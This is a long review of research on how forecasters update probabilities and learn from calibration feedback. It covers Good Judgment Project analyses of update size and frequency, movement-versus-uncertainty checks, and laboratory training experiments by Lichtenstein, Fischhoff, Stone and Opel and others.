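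In the experiment with stated probabilities, participants learned after every round of ten balls whether and when the switch had happened. They improved early in the session, then stopped improving while still showing a good deal of system neglect. The experiment was one sitting of eighteen rounds, so it is little evidence about the effects of years of practice. But it shows that frequent updating followed by prompt, accurate outcome feedback isn't always enough to correct the size of people's updates.

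*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2025) examines the starting point instead. In a student experiment in April 2024, 118 participants saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, where white squares stood for successful projects, and the computer picked one square at random. Participants estimated the chance that it was white, saw the result of a test that was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and then revised their estimate.

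The right size for such a revision depends heavily on the starting point. If a test is right 80% of the time, a favourable result should move a person who starts at 50% up by 30 points, but a person who starts at 90% up by only 7. The participants changed their estimates by about the same amount wherever they started, which Chan and colleagues say fits a rule of thumb of moving by a fixed amount. This is a concern for anyone who has learned that good forecasters move from 0.4 to 0.35, because a five-point change can be far too small near 50% and far too large near 5%.

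The researchers also varied how well participants knew their starting point. Some grids appeared for a quarter of a second and others for up to 30 seconds, long enough to count the squares. This shouldn't have changed the average update, because someone who is unsure whether the grid has 60 or 80 white squares should react to the test as if it had 70. But people moved 8 points less than they should have after a brief look and 12 points less after a long one. In the long-look rounds, 41 of the 118 never updated. When asked, 97 agreed that the surer they were of the first number, the less they should respond to the test.

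Those 97 were wrong about this task, but their belief is sensible in some others. When estimating how often a coin lands heads, a person should give the next flip less weight after ten thousand flips. A forecaster who has spent a week on her first number may treat it like an estimate from ten thousand flips, though it is more like the counted grid. The work there showed how likely the event was but did not show how strong the next piece of news would be as evidence.

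### What a log can reveal

These mistakes show up in the averages. Augenblick and Rabin consider someone who gives an event a 20% chance and is about to get a signal that is right 80% of the time. The signal will be favourable 32% of the time. The table adds each kind of reader's average over many such cases.

| Reader | After a favourable signal | After an unfavourable signal | Average next forecast | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
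|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 50% | 6% | 20% | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Counts the signal twice | 80% | 2% | 27% | 0.138 | 0.098 |
| Half-counts the signal | 33% | 11% | 18% | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Half-forgets the starting point | 67% | 11% | 29% | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| Counts the starting point twice | 20% | 2% | 7% | 0.023 | 0.098 |

Only the rational reader's average stays at 20%. Readers who overreact to the signal, or give too little weight to what they knew before, move their forecasts more than their uncertainty falls, while readers who make the opposite errors move them less.

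The log-keeper can run this check on her own record. She squares every change in her forecasts on resolved questions, including the last change to 0% or 100%, and adds up the squares to get total movement. Then she divides that by the sum of p(1 − p), where p is her first forecast on each question. A rational forecaster's ratio would average near 1. A ratio of 1.2 would mean 20% too much movement, which is what Augenblick and Rabin found in the Good Judgment Project's data. They advise against using the test until total movement reaches at least 3, which takes a dozen or more questions that start near 50%.

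A high ratio can also come from noise. If the forecasts she enters vary randomly around her real belief with a standard deviation of three points, each update adds about 0.0018 of spurious movement. Over a hundred updates on a question that stays near 50%, this adds up to 0.18, which is most of the budget. Yet the noise worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0018. A frequent updater with a high ratio may therefore be losing little accuracy.

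A good ratio also doesn't prove that a forecaster follows the news. Somebody who ignores a piece of evidence makes the same forecasts as a rational person who never received it, and so passes. Calibration can also miss bad updating. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who bases every forecast on the latest signal and forgets the earlier ones. If each day's signal is right 75% of the time on a question that starts at 50%, she will say 75% on some days and 25% on others, and be perfectly calibrated. But she never gets any closer to an answer, and on average she uses up her whole budget in three days.

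The largest gap is that the check does not test the skill behind the first forecast, because the budget depends on the forecaster's own starting number. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people who updated correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50% failed the test about as rarely as people who made no mistake. Someone could open every question at 50%, respond to each piece of news by exactly the right amount, and have a ratio of 1 year after year. If she learned enough about elections and courts to rightly open some questions at 10% and others at 90%, her ratio would still be 1.

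## Forecasting tournaments: do frequent, small updaters predict better?

Probability theory gives no reason to prefer small updates to large ones, so the evidence for them has to come from the records of people who forecast real events. Probably the largest such record comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast almost 500 questions about world politics. Atanasov and colleagues analyzed this record and found that the most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts.

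The researchers wanted a way to spot good forecasters early. A company hiring an analyst has no track record to judge her by, and a question about the effects of climate change may take decades to resolve. If certain habits go along with accuracy, a manager could look for those habits instead. A habit can serve that purpose without making anyone more accurate, just as worn-out running shoes help to identify keen runners without making them faster.

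### How the study worked

The forecasters worked without seeing one another's predictions. They picked their own questions, gave each a probability and could change it until the question closed, typically after about 81 days. The project scored them for each day of a question, using their latest probability. Everyone who forecast on at least 25 questions in a season got a gift certificate however well they did, and a leaderboard showed the fifty most accurate.

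Atanasov and colleagues studied the 515 people who had updated their forecasts on at least ten questions, using a set of 481 questions. They measured updating habits on one half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half. This split matters because a single surprise can both make a forecast inaccurate and force a large update. Measuring both on the same questions would therefore link large updates to bad scores even among equally skilled people.

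People's updating habits were stable across the two halves, with correlations of 0.98 for update frequency and 0.79 for update magnitude, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. Both habits also predicted accuracy on the other half. People who made larger updates had higher (worse) Brier scores (correlation 0.45), and people who updated more often had lower (better) ones (correlation −0.32).

In the study's statistical model, an untrained forecaster with average habits would have a Brier score of 0.36, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone whose average update was 10 points would score 0.33, and someone whose average was 31 points would score 0.39. Scores varied by the same amount with frequency, from 0.33 for someone who made 2.8 forecasts per question to 0.39 for someone who made 1.1. These figures compare people who already had different habits, so they don't show what would happen if a forecaster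 changed habits.

Update magnitude also largely reflected skill that a track record would have shown anyway. When the researchers added each person's accuracy on the first half of their questions to the model, the weight on update magnitude fell by about three quarters and the weight on frequency by about half.

### What "small" and "frequent" meant

The median forecaster in this study made 1.6 forecasts per question, including the first, and had an average update of 19 points. The researchers split people into groups at these medians, so someone who changed her forecast once on two questions out of three, by 18 points each time, would have counted as a small, frequent updater. The popular advice suggests much smaller and more frequent updates, such as a five-point change every few days.

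The middle half of the forecasters averaged between 14 and 24 points per update. The study mostly compares these people with one another, so it provides little evidence about whether five-point steps are better than ten-point ones.

Superforecasters came closer to the popular picture of frequent, small updates. The 175 whom Atanasov and colleagues analyzed separately averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per update. On a question that stays open for three months, that is about one update every three weeks.

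The often-quoted and much lower figure of 3.5 points can't be the superforecasters' average update on this measure, though it could be true of one very active person. Atanasov and colleagues averaged updates within each question first and then across questions, so a question with 20 one-point changes counted no more than a question with a single 40-point change. Counting every update equally would give a lower figure for anyone who makes most of her updates on a few questions.

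Forecasters could also re-enter their existing forecast, and the average person did so in 19% of her entries. People who did this more often were slightly less accurate. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that some of them were clinging to a first impression or thought their number was good enough. Deadlines may also help explain the lower accuracy. About 92% of the questions the researchers could classify depended on timing, as in "will this happen by May?" On such a question, a forecaster who re-enters 10% after six quiet weeks has usually missed a small drop in the probability, because less time remains for the event to happen.

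### Better discrimination

The table breaks down each group's Brier score. Uncertainty was 0.583 for all four groups, because they covered the same questions.

| Group | People | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent updates | 164 | 0.023 | 0.174 | 0.432 |
| Small, infrequent updates | 94 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.394 |
| Large, frequent updates | 93 | 0.014 | 0.224 | 0.374 |
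| Small, frequent updates | 164 | 0.002 | 0.293 | 0.292 |

The best group beat the worst by 0.140, with discrimination accounting for 0.119 of the difference and calibration for 0.021. The small, frequent updaters were almost perfectly calibrated, but their main advantage was being better at telling which events were likely.

People who made frequent, large updates did slightly better than people who made infrequent, small ones. Frequent updaters were ahead of infrequent ones by 0.058 among people who made large updates and by 0.102 among people who made small ones. Small updaters were ahead of large updaters by 0.038 among people who updated rarely and by 0.082 among people who updated often. In this table, at least, frequency made more difference than size. The table doesn't adjust for other differences between the groups, such as intelligence or training.

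### Good openings and good finishes

Small updates and frequent updates were correlated with accuracy for different reasons. Forecasters whose average update was one standard deviation smaller had first forecasts that were 0.12 standard deviations better, but last forecasts that were only 0.04 better.

Suppose two people forecast whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. One starts at 15% and the other at 50%. In May the bank hints that it will wait, and both rightly move to 5%. The first person has updated by 10 points and the second by 45, though they handled the news equally well. They differed in skill only in their opening forecasts, and the first person's update was smaller because that person started closer to 5%.

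According to Atanasov and colleagues, people who make small updates seem to know how far to trust their earlier forecasts, and are usually right to trust them. If so, the log-keeper who wants to make smaller updates should improve her first forecast rather than try to limit her updates directly.

Frequent updaters did better only in their last forecasts, which were 0.18 standard deviations better for each extra standard deviation of update frequency. Some of this is due to timing, because people who update often tend to have entered their latest number more recently. A forecast made on a question's closing day scored about 0.73 standard deviations better than one made on its opening day. After allowing for when each forecast was made, frequent updaters were still about 0.1 standard deviations ahead.

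If frequent correction built skill, people who had made many updates should have made more accurate first forecasts on new questions than people who had made few. Among people whose updates were similar in size, they didn't. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the study didn't follow people from one season to the next, so the frequent updaters could have started out worse and caught up. That seems unlikely, because they scored higher than others on a political knowledge test before the season began.

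### Would smaller updates have helped?

To test whether people were updating too much or too little, the researchers kept each person's first forecast, made all later updates up to 30% larger or smaller, and scored the resulting final forecast. The forecaster who went from 25% to 45% to 9% on whether Assad would lose power would have gone from 25% to 51% to 4% with updates 30% larger, and from 25% to 39% to 14% with updates 30% smaller.

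Shrinking everyone's updates made their scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% made scores 0.3% better. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. The rest would not have gained from any of the changes tested. Even the small updaters would have scored about 0.7% better with larger updates.

Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that telling forecasters to make small updates would make them more accurate. Their simulation suggests that the advice would slightly reduce accuracy if people followed it by shrinking the updates they would otherwise have made.

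The simulation also partly answers the worry that small updaters change their forecasts too slowly. If they had been stopping well short of where the evidence pointed, the gain from larger updates would have been much bigger than 0.7%. But the researchers scored only the last forecast, and scaling every update by the same amount just scales the total distance from the first number to the last. The treaty forecaster who moves from 80% to 30% over ten weeks gets the same score as someone who makes the whole move on the first day, so the simulation can't show whether forecasters updated too late.

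The budget for movement helps a little here, because people who concede too slowly should move less than their budget on average. Small updaters exceeded theirs by 0.006, which is hard to distinguish from zero, so they show no sign of systematic slowness. Random noise in the numbers they entered could be hiding some slowness, though.

Everyone else moved too much, with large updaters exceeding their budget by 0.074, infrequent updaters by 0.044 and frequent updaters by 0.024. For comparison, the whole budget for a question that opens at 20% is 0.16.

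This looks like overreaction, but most people in the simulation would have gained from larger updates. Overconfident first forecasts could explain both results. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to each of a series of events that in fact happen 30% of the time, and ignores all the news until the results come in. Her average movement will be about 0.27, against a budget of about 0.05. If she had instead moved half as far as the news warranted, she would still have exceeded the budget, even though the simulation would show that she'd have gained from larger updates.

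### Superforecasters and quiet questions

Among the 175 superforecasters, those who made smaller updates were again more accurate, and the link was as strong as in the main group. The link between update frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker and not statistically significant. Atanasov and colleagues attribute the lack of significance mostly to the smaller sample, but they also suggest that extra updates may bring diminishing benefits and might eventually do harm. Teamwork may also have weakened the link, since superforecasters worked in teams of 12 to 15 and a person who missed a piece of news could hear about it from a teammate.

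The link between update size and accuracy depended on the kind of question. In about 73% of the questions, timing was relevant and the event didn't happen. On those questions, the probability in a good forecast usually falls towards zero in small steps, and people who made small updates were clearly more accurate. On the rest, the link was about a third as strong and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The link between update frequency and accuracy was about the same in both sets.

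Atanasov and colleagues read these results as consistent with their main finding, and only 165 people had answered enough of the remaining questions for the test. Still, the evidence for small steps is firm only for questions on which nothing dramatic happened. The researchers say their results may not carry over to sport, where one event can change a whole season, or to drug trials, where the news comes in a few large pieces.

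Atanasov and colleagues also mention a contrary result from business. In a 2009 study of companies' supply chains, Fildes and three co-authors found that experts' small adjustments to a statistical model's forecasts made them worse, while larger adjustments improved them. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that people may judge their own past numbers better than a machine's, and that experts may have made some of the small adjustments mainly to show they were paying attention. People can also update to look diligent in a tournament or a private log.

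### The same tournament, season by season

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to rate the written reasons that Good Judgment Project participants gave for their forecasts, and compared these ratings with older signs of skill. The comparison covers three pairs of consecutive seasons, with 270, 209 and 511 forecasters.

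The best predictor of a person's accuracy in one season was their accuracy in the previous season, with an average correlation of 0.70. The next best were update magnitude (0.57), ratings of written reasons (0.55), and the number of forecasts per question (0.52). The length of the written reasons was a weaker predictor (0.30).

Karvetski and colleagues measured updating in the same season as the accuracy they compared it with, so their figures for updating don't independently confirm the link from one season to the next. Only past accuracy came from the season before. Their measure of accuracy also covers the whole life of each question, which favors people who keep their forecasts current, and it gives more weight to people who answered more questions. Frequent updaters keep their forecasts current and answer more questions. Both studies also use data from the same tournament, so any peculiarity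 of its questions or volunteers would affect both.

Their other test avoids some of these problems because it scores only forecasters' first forecasts, each against the median of up to eleven forecasts that other people had just made. Update magnitude and past accuracy each had a correlation of 0.13 with accuracy on this test, while the number of forecasts per question had a correlation of 0.09. All the correlations are low because a single outcome is mostly luck. Their ranking fits Atanasov and colleagues' finding that people who make small updates tend to make accurate first forecasts.

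The correlation of 0.70 means that people who forecast better than others in one year mostly did so again in the next, which leaves limited room for any habit to change the ranking. Forecasters could still have learned, because these scores compare them with each other, and the correlation would be just as high if everyone had improved by the same amount.

### Changing the way of scoring

A forecaster can improve an ordinary Brier score by waiting. If a question is open for ten days and the event happens, someone who forecasts 70% from the first day scores 0.18. Someone who first forecasts on the tenth day, at 90%, gets a better score of 0.02, because the ordinary score leaves out the days on which she had no forecast.

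Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, argue that such scores measure something other than foresight. They propose giving people the score of a fifty-fifty guess for each day they are silent, and weighting errors more heavily as the deadline approaches because forecasting gets easier with time. In the example, the person who waited would score about 0.41 and the other would still score 0.18. They applied several scoring rules to 9,694 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's data.

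People who made larger updates still had worse scores under every rule, with regression weights of 0.24 to 0.28, on a scale the researchers liken to a correlation. Nearly every other trait they tested, including update frequency, had a very small link to scores or none. The evidence for small updates is therefore stronger than the evidence for frequent ones, even under rules that ought to reward people for staying up to date. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because Schuler and colleagues examined one variable at a time and used scores on single questions, which are noisier than a person's average over dozens.

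Their explanation for the link is that people only have to update when their predictions turn out to be wrong, so a large update is a sign of a bad forecast. That is too strong, because a sound forecast also has to change when news arrives. But it's the same idea as the central bank example, and it implies that large updates mostly result from poor initial forecasts.

Schuler and colleagues also found that training and teamwork, which were linked to better ordinary Brier scores, had no link with the scores that take timing into account. They suggest that training sessions and team meetings may delay people's first forecasts. Putting superforecasters together in teams had the strongest link of all. The researchers take this as evidence for their preferred rule, which separates superforecasters from other people more sharply than the alternatives do. That argument is somewhat circular, since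 the project had picked the superforecasters for their good Brier scores. The doubts about training come from this one reanalysis and depend on treating a late forecast as a fault.

### A tournament where updating didn't matter

Liu, Clark and colleagues report a different result in *Utilizing Correlational Analysis to Identify Traits of Successful Forecasters*, a research poster on the Human Progress Forecasting Tournament. Participants forecast the number of non-state conflicts, the US poverty rate, global infant mortality and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. They made their estimates alone, then could revise them after seeing other people's estimates and reasons. The poster covers forecasts for the first year.

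Liu and colleagues expected people who revised more to be more accurate, because revising might be a sign of intellectual humility. They found no relationship between the amount of change and the size of the error, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.01. They point out that few participants changed their estimates at all, which left little variation to study.

Chen's (2023) undergraduate thesis, *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, gives more detail on what appears to be the same tournament. In the first year, 518 members of the public took part. They read the views of five fictional "teammates", which the organisers had adapted from experts' answers. Half saw five similar opinions and the rest saw five varied ones. People who saw similar opinions revised their estimates more often, but revised estimates were no more accurate than the originals in the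 three subjects that Chen analysed.

This study is weak evidence about the habit that Tetlock and Gardner recommend, because participants had one chance to revise, in the same sitting, rather than following the news over weeks. It does weigh against treating the willingness to change a number as a virtue in itself, since some participants changed theirs because five opinions agreed with one another, and they gained nothing by it.

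### Effort, news and the reason for an update

Frequent updaters in the Good Judgment Project logged in more often than other participants, answered more questions and clicked on more of the news links that the website displayed. They knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that update frequency reflects how much information a person takes in.

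Small updaters had higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) than other forecasters, but they were no more active and clicked on no more news. The researchers take update magnitude as a sign of how well people use information, and they point out that this answers a common complaint that tournaments only measure hard work.

These results don't show whether frequent updating helps people who follow the news equally closely. Atanasov and colleagues had click records for only two of the four seasons, and they left the measures of activity out of their models of accuracy. Clicks also don't capture news read in a printed newspaper. Suppose two people read the same news for a year, and one enters a new forecast each time her opinion shifts while the other waits until the end of the month. The second person's score would suffer somewhat from out-of-date forecasts, but her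 judgement might be just as good.

The results are also harder to interpret because forecasters chose their own questions. On average, they attempted 113 of the study's 481. Somebody who follows Turkish politics will probably choose questions on Turkey, update her forecasts often and do well. Comparing her with other people on the same questions corrects for how hard the questions were, but not for how much she already knew. Splitting her questions at random doesn't help either, because both halves will include many questions on subjects she likes.

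Nobody in these studies told one group of forecasters to update more often and another less often. In the study by Atanasov and colleagues, the project randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour-long training course. Those who took it made somewhat smaller updates, but the course taught several things at once.

The most serious gap in the evidence on admitting errors is still that the numbers don't show why a forecast changed. Some of that information is in the comments that forecasters could write with each forecast. Karvetski and colleagues counted 424,764 comments but excluded most of them, including everything after a person's first comment on a question, because they wanted to study how people reason when they begin. They describe the later comments as mostly procedural, with frequent mentions of time having passed, and one stock phrase for affirming an earlier forecast appears more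 than 37,000 times. This suggests that many updates were routine responses to an approaching deadline.

None of the 60 patterns that the language model looked for identifies forecasters who write that their earlier reasoning was faulty. The one pattern for errors covers only a mismatch between the written reasons and the number, such as calling an event unlikely and then giving it 90%, and it was so rare that the researchers dropped it. Someone could search the later comments for admissions of faulty reasoning and check whether the forecasters who made them gave more accurate first forecasts on their next questions.

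## Laboratory experiments on calibration feedback

Tournament records can't settle whether regular correction builds skill, because the forecasters chose how often to correct themselves. In laboratory experiments, researchers can choose who gets feedback, what kind and how much. Many of these experiments use general-knowledge questions, because a volunteer can answer hundreds in a few hours and the researchers already know the answers. Most of the experiments study calibration, the part of forecasting that feedback seems to change most easily.

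### One round of training

Suppose the log-keeper answers 200 questions such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people. For each, she picks an answer and says how sure she is, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. Then she groups her answers by confidence and counts how many in each group were right. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes the table's hit rates at 70%, 90% and 100% as typical of untrained people.

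| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 100% | 60 | 48 | 80% |

Her average confidence was 79% and she got 67% right, so she was overconfident by 12 percentage points. Her Brier score was 0.454 on the 0 to 2 scale, slightly worse than the 0.442 she would have got by saying 67% every time.

Now she adjusts her stated confidence, saying 80% when she feels certain, 75% when she would have said 90%, and so on down the table. If her next 200 answers follow the same pattern, her score improves to 0.415. She then groups the new answers, compares her stated confidence with the hit rate in each group, and adjusts again. She still gets 67% of the questions right, because adjusting her confidence doesn't teach her anything about cities.

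### What each kind of feedback can teach

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) distinguishes three kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback is the right answer to a question. Performance feedback is a summary of someone's own record, like the table above. Environmental feedback is information about the thing being judged, such as telling a doctor that a high fever goes with pneumonia.

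For the log-keeper, the news that the mayor lost is outcome feedback, and her year-end tally of how many of her 80% forecasts came true is performance feedback. The fact that one sitting mayor in ten loses is environmental feedback.

These kinds of feedback are likely to have different effects. From the tally, she can learn that her 80% forecasts are too high on average, but not which of them to doubt. The fact about mayors helps her separate likely defeats from unlikely ones, but not decide how far to trust her own judgment. Outcomes contain some of both kinds of information, but she has to extract it herself, and they depend partly on luck.

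### Eleven sessions of 200 judgments

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had twelve participants make 200 judgments in each of eleven sessions. After every session, each participant received a calibration graph and scores, and discussed them with a researcher for five to ten minutes. On questions of comparable difficulty, average overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, according to Koriat and colleagues. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern.

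Ten further rounds of correction, or 2,000 more judgments, added very little, which weakens the idea that many rounds build more skill than a few. Koriat and colleagues suggest that participants learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. If so, they had little left to learn once they had made those adjustments.

Chance also limits what people could have learned from later rounds. With 200 answers, it typically makes a person's measured overconfidence about three points too high or too low. The first round could barely reveal a bias of six points. For someone who had cut that bias to two points, the remaining error would be smaller than the noise, and the best response to the graph would be to change nothing.

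But a single round in this experiment was large. A forecaster who resolves 100 questions a year would need two years to get as much feedback as participants got in their first session, so she could reasonably expect her calibration to keep improving during that time. The result is a much bigger problem for someone who expects calibration to keep improving year after year.

The experiment also left out the practice that advocates of small admissions care about most, writing down particular mistakes, such as forgetting to look up a base rate. During the training, nobody told the participants the right answer to any question. They learned that their 90% answers were right too rarely, but not that they had the wrong idea about Las Vegas, so they had no particular mistakes to examine and no way of getting better at the questions. Stone and Opel note that the participants' discrimination didn't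 improve.

The calibration part of the participants' Brier score fell from 0.015 to 0.005 on a scale of 0 to 1, equivalent to a drop of 0.02 on the 0 to 2 scale used in the Good Judgment Project. In that project, the small, frequent updaters beat the large, infrequent ones by 0.140, and calibration accounted for 0.021 of the difference. An improvement the size of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's would close about a seventh of that gap, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were very different. About a third of their participants seemed to use probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training, and had less to gain.

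### Feedback about oneself, facts about the subject

Stone and Opel compared two kinds of feedback on a single task. They showed 84 undergraduates, none of whom knew much about art history, 100 slides of artworks, half easy and half hard. The students judged the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as medieval or Renaissance, and then split into three groups.

For the group that got performance feedback, a researcher spent a few minutes explaining each student's calibration graph and advised against using extreme probabilities when they weren't justified. Another group heard a 30-minute lecture on art history and kept a handout listing the main features of each period. The rest did an unrelated task. Then everyone judged 100 new slides. The table shows the results for the hard slides, with the researchers' discrimination figures doubled to match the 0 to 2 scale.

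| Group | Overconfidence before / after | Discrimination before / after | Correct before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 18.8 / 10.6 points | 0.096 / 0.078 | 56% / 58% |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 / 18.4 points | 0.108 / 0.184 | 57% / 71% |
| No feedback | 18.8 / 16.8 points | 0.109 / 0.112 | 58% / 60% |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The lecture greatly improved discrimination but slightly increased overconfidence. It harmed calibration more on the easy slides, where the students who heard it improved from 74% to 81% correct, but their confidence rose faster than their accuracy and their overconfidence grew from 4 points to 11. Stone and Opel think the handout made the periods look simpler than they were. The students knew they had learned something but couldn't judge how much, so they overestimated it.

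After seeing their graphs, the students who received performance feedback rarely answered 0% or 100%, the most common answers in the other groups. Most of their judgments fell between 30% and 70%. This change accounted for most of the drop in their overconfidence, but it left them slightly underconfident on the easy slides.

On the hard slides, all three groups began with Brier scores worse than 0.5, the score a person gets by always saying 50%. The lecture improved the average score by 0.107, performance feedback by 0.068 and the unrelated task by 0.027. Only the lecture group's improvement was clearly larger than the unrelated-task group's.

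A forecaster who spends the winter reading about city politics may therefore improve her forecasts more than one who spends it studying her own calibration chart. But she should still check the chart, because the reading will probably make her overconfident.

### Learning from outcomes alone

Most people outside a laboratory get only outcomes. They hear who won the election, and nobody hands them a graph.

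Stone and Opel describe a 1987 experiment in which Hal Arkes and three co-authors gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Only half of the participants then learned the right answers. On the next 30 questions, those who had seen the answers were slightly underconfident, while the others were overconfident.

The shock of doing badly seems to have caused the improvement in calibration. In a 1997 study by Stankov and Crawford, telling people the answers on a vocabulary test made them more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing well. Stone and Opel infer that learning outcomes improves calibration when it gives people an accurate impression of how well they are doing. Arkes and his co-authors chose practice questions that would humble people, but a forecaster's first five results could just as easily be flattering.

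Outcomes that arrive without such a shock usually have a weak effect. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 forecasts of college football games in each of four weekly sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Seeing only the results had very little effect on their forecasts. Feedback on calibration worked, but the improvement came in one step, between the second and third sessions. Feedback on discrimination did little more than the results alone.

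In this experiment, calibration improved after the second round of feedback, when people had made 110 forecasts. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's larger sessions, it improved after the first round, when people had made 200 judgments. Two experiments are too few to establish a rule, but both fit the idea that people need a hundred or more judgments to see their own pattern of errors, and that one correction then produces most of the improvement.

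Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, review older experiments on outcome feedback. They find that it tends to reduce bias in people's confidence when the questions are related, such as a long series asking which of two European capitals is larger, but mostly has no effect when the questions are unrelated general-knowledge ones. In the capitals experiment, by Subbotin (1996), feedback helped only when the questions were easy and people had been underconfident.

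In theory, related questions should be different from independent ones. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that a person who knows all the earlier outcomes when she makes each judgment should always expect to be calibrated. Without those outcomes, she should expect to be calibrated only if she thinks the events are independent of one another.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of fifty events that will all happen if one bill passes and won't happen otherwise. She can know in advance that her hit rate will be either 100% or 0% and still believe that 70% is the right number for each event. Once she learns one outcome, she knows the other forty-nine. Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that training people to be calibrated might be misplaced. That seems too strong, given how often people are overconfident about unrelated facts, but the point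 does apply to a log full of forecasts that rest on the same assumption.

Seeing outcomes helps people least when a forecast combines several clues. In one common type of experiment, people predict something like a student's exam grade from past grades, coursework and attendance, and then see the real grade. Niu and Harvey report that with more than two or three clues, people generally fail to learn from the results, and in complex tasks they can get worse. Todd and Hammond proposed one explanation in 1965, that people who learn a forecast was too high still don't know which clue they relied on too much. Most political forecasts combine more than three clues.

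How outcomes are presented may also matter. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (1995), Onkal and Muradoğlu had 68 business students in Turkey forecast the weekly price changes of 34 companies for four weeks. One group saw the latest prices marked on a chart. A second group also saw each company's actual change beside their own probabilities from the week before, and a third group got that plus their scores and calibration figures.

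All three groups ended the study better calibrated than they began, but part of this was luck. The researchers calculated the calibration error of a hypothetical forecaster who gave every outcome the same probability each week. That error fell from 0.079 to 0.057 between the first week and the last, although the forecasts never changed. The error of the students who saw only prices fell by about the same amount, from 0.061 to 0.035. In the other two groups it fell by about twice as much, from 0.088 to 0.030 and from 0.078 to 0.029.

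So there is some support for writing each result next to its forecast. But only the students who also received their scores improved their overall Brier scores, and only slightly. Their median in the final week was 0.818 on the 0 to 2 scale, compared with 0.833 for giving every outcome the same chance and 0.811 for copying the previous week's frequencies.

### Better judgment or lower numbers?

People who lower their confidence after feedback may have learned to notice when their reasoning is shaky, or they may have learned only to say 70% where they used to say 80%. Both would look like better calibration on a single test of fixed difficulty. Varying the difficulty can distinguish them, because people who notice shaky reasoning will become less sure on hard questions and surer on easy ones, while those who have only lowered their numbers will be too low on the easy ones.

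Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran almost exactly this test on some of the people they had trained. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), they gave 500 general-knowledge questions to three groups. Fifteen people had gone through the earlier training three months to a year before, and twelve had no training. The other eight, including the two researchers, were experts who had read the literature on overconfidence.

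The table includes a measure of sensitivity, which compares how much more confident people were on easy questions than on hard ones with how much more accurate they were. Ideal sensitivity is 1, and someone who is equally confident about everything has a sensitivity of 0.

| Group | Correct | Overconfidence | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +5.7 points | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | −2.9 points | 0.30 |
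| Experts | 75% | −6.8 points | 0.60 |

Trained people had kept some of what they learned. They claimed certainty on 10% of the questions and were right on 96% of those, while untrained people claimed it on 22% and were right on 85%. The trained group had the best calibration of the three groups, but it was no more sensitive to difficulty than people who had never been trained. Accuracy across all participants was about 24 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones, but a trained person's confidence rose by only about 7 points, a sensitivity of 0.30.

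Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that trained people would have been best calibrated on a test where they answered 63% of the questions correctly. The trained group had answered 67% correctly both in the last round of training and on this test. The researchers conclude that the group may not have been better calibrated in general, and may have been lucky to get a test about as hard as the ones they had practised on.

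The experts overcorrected in a different way. They had learned from other people's results that overconfidence is common, were determined to avoid it, and became underconfident. They were more sensitive to difficulty than the other groups, though all eight fell well short of the ideal. The 1983 final report on this research, Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, describes the experts' adjustment as a technical correction and argues that greater sensitivity requires people to change how they think as well as the numbers they state.

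A later study of professionals supports the same conclusion. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour online course sold by Hubbard Decision Research. The course includes six tests with feedback and teaches several techniques. One is to imagine choosing between two ways to win $1,000, either by having the right answer or by spinning a wheel whose chance of paying out equals one's stated confidence. Anyone who prefers the wheel should lower their stated confidence.

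The analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger, and gave 20 ranges, each of which they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better after it. On the true-or-false questions, they were underconfident before the course and more so afterwards. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course taught people to be less confident, whether or not they needed to be. They point out that its materials mostly warn about overconfidence, and show two degrees of it but only one of underconfidence.

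The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from practice or from differences between the two sets of questions. But practice wouldn't easily explain why people got better at one task and worse at the other. Kelly and Mandel also found no link between how much an analyst improved on ranges and how much on true-or-false questions, which they take as a further sign that the analysts hadn't learned to monitor their own judgment. This is weak evidence. With only 20 questions of each type, an analyst's hit rate on a test will vary by about nine points by chance, enough to hide a real link. And if the course had simply lowered everyone's confidence, the analysts whose confidence dropped most on one task should also have dropped most on the other, but they didn't.

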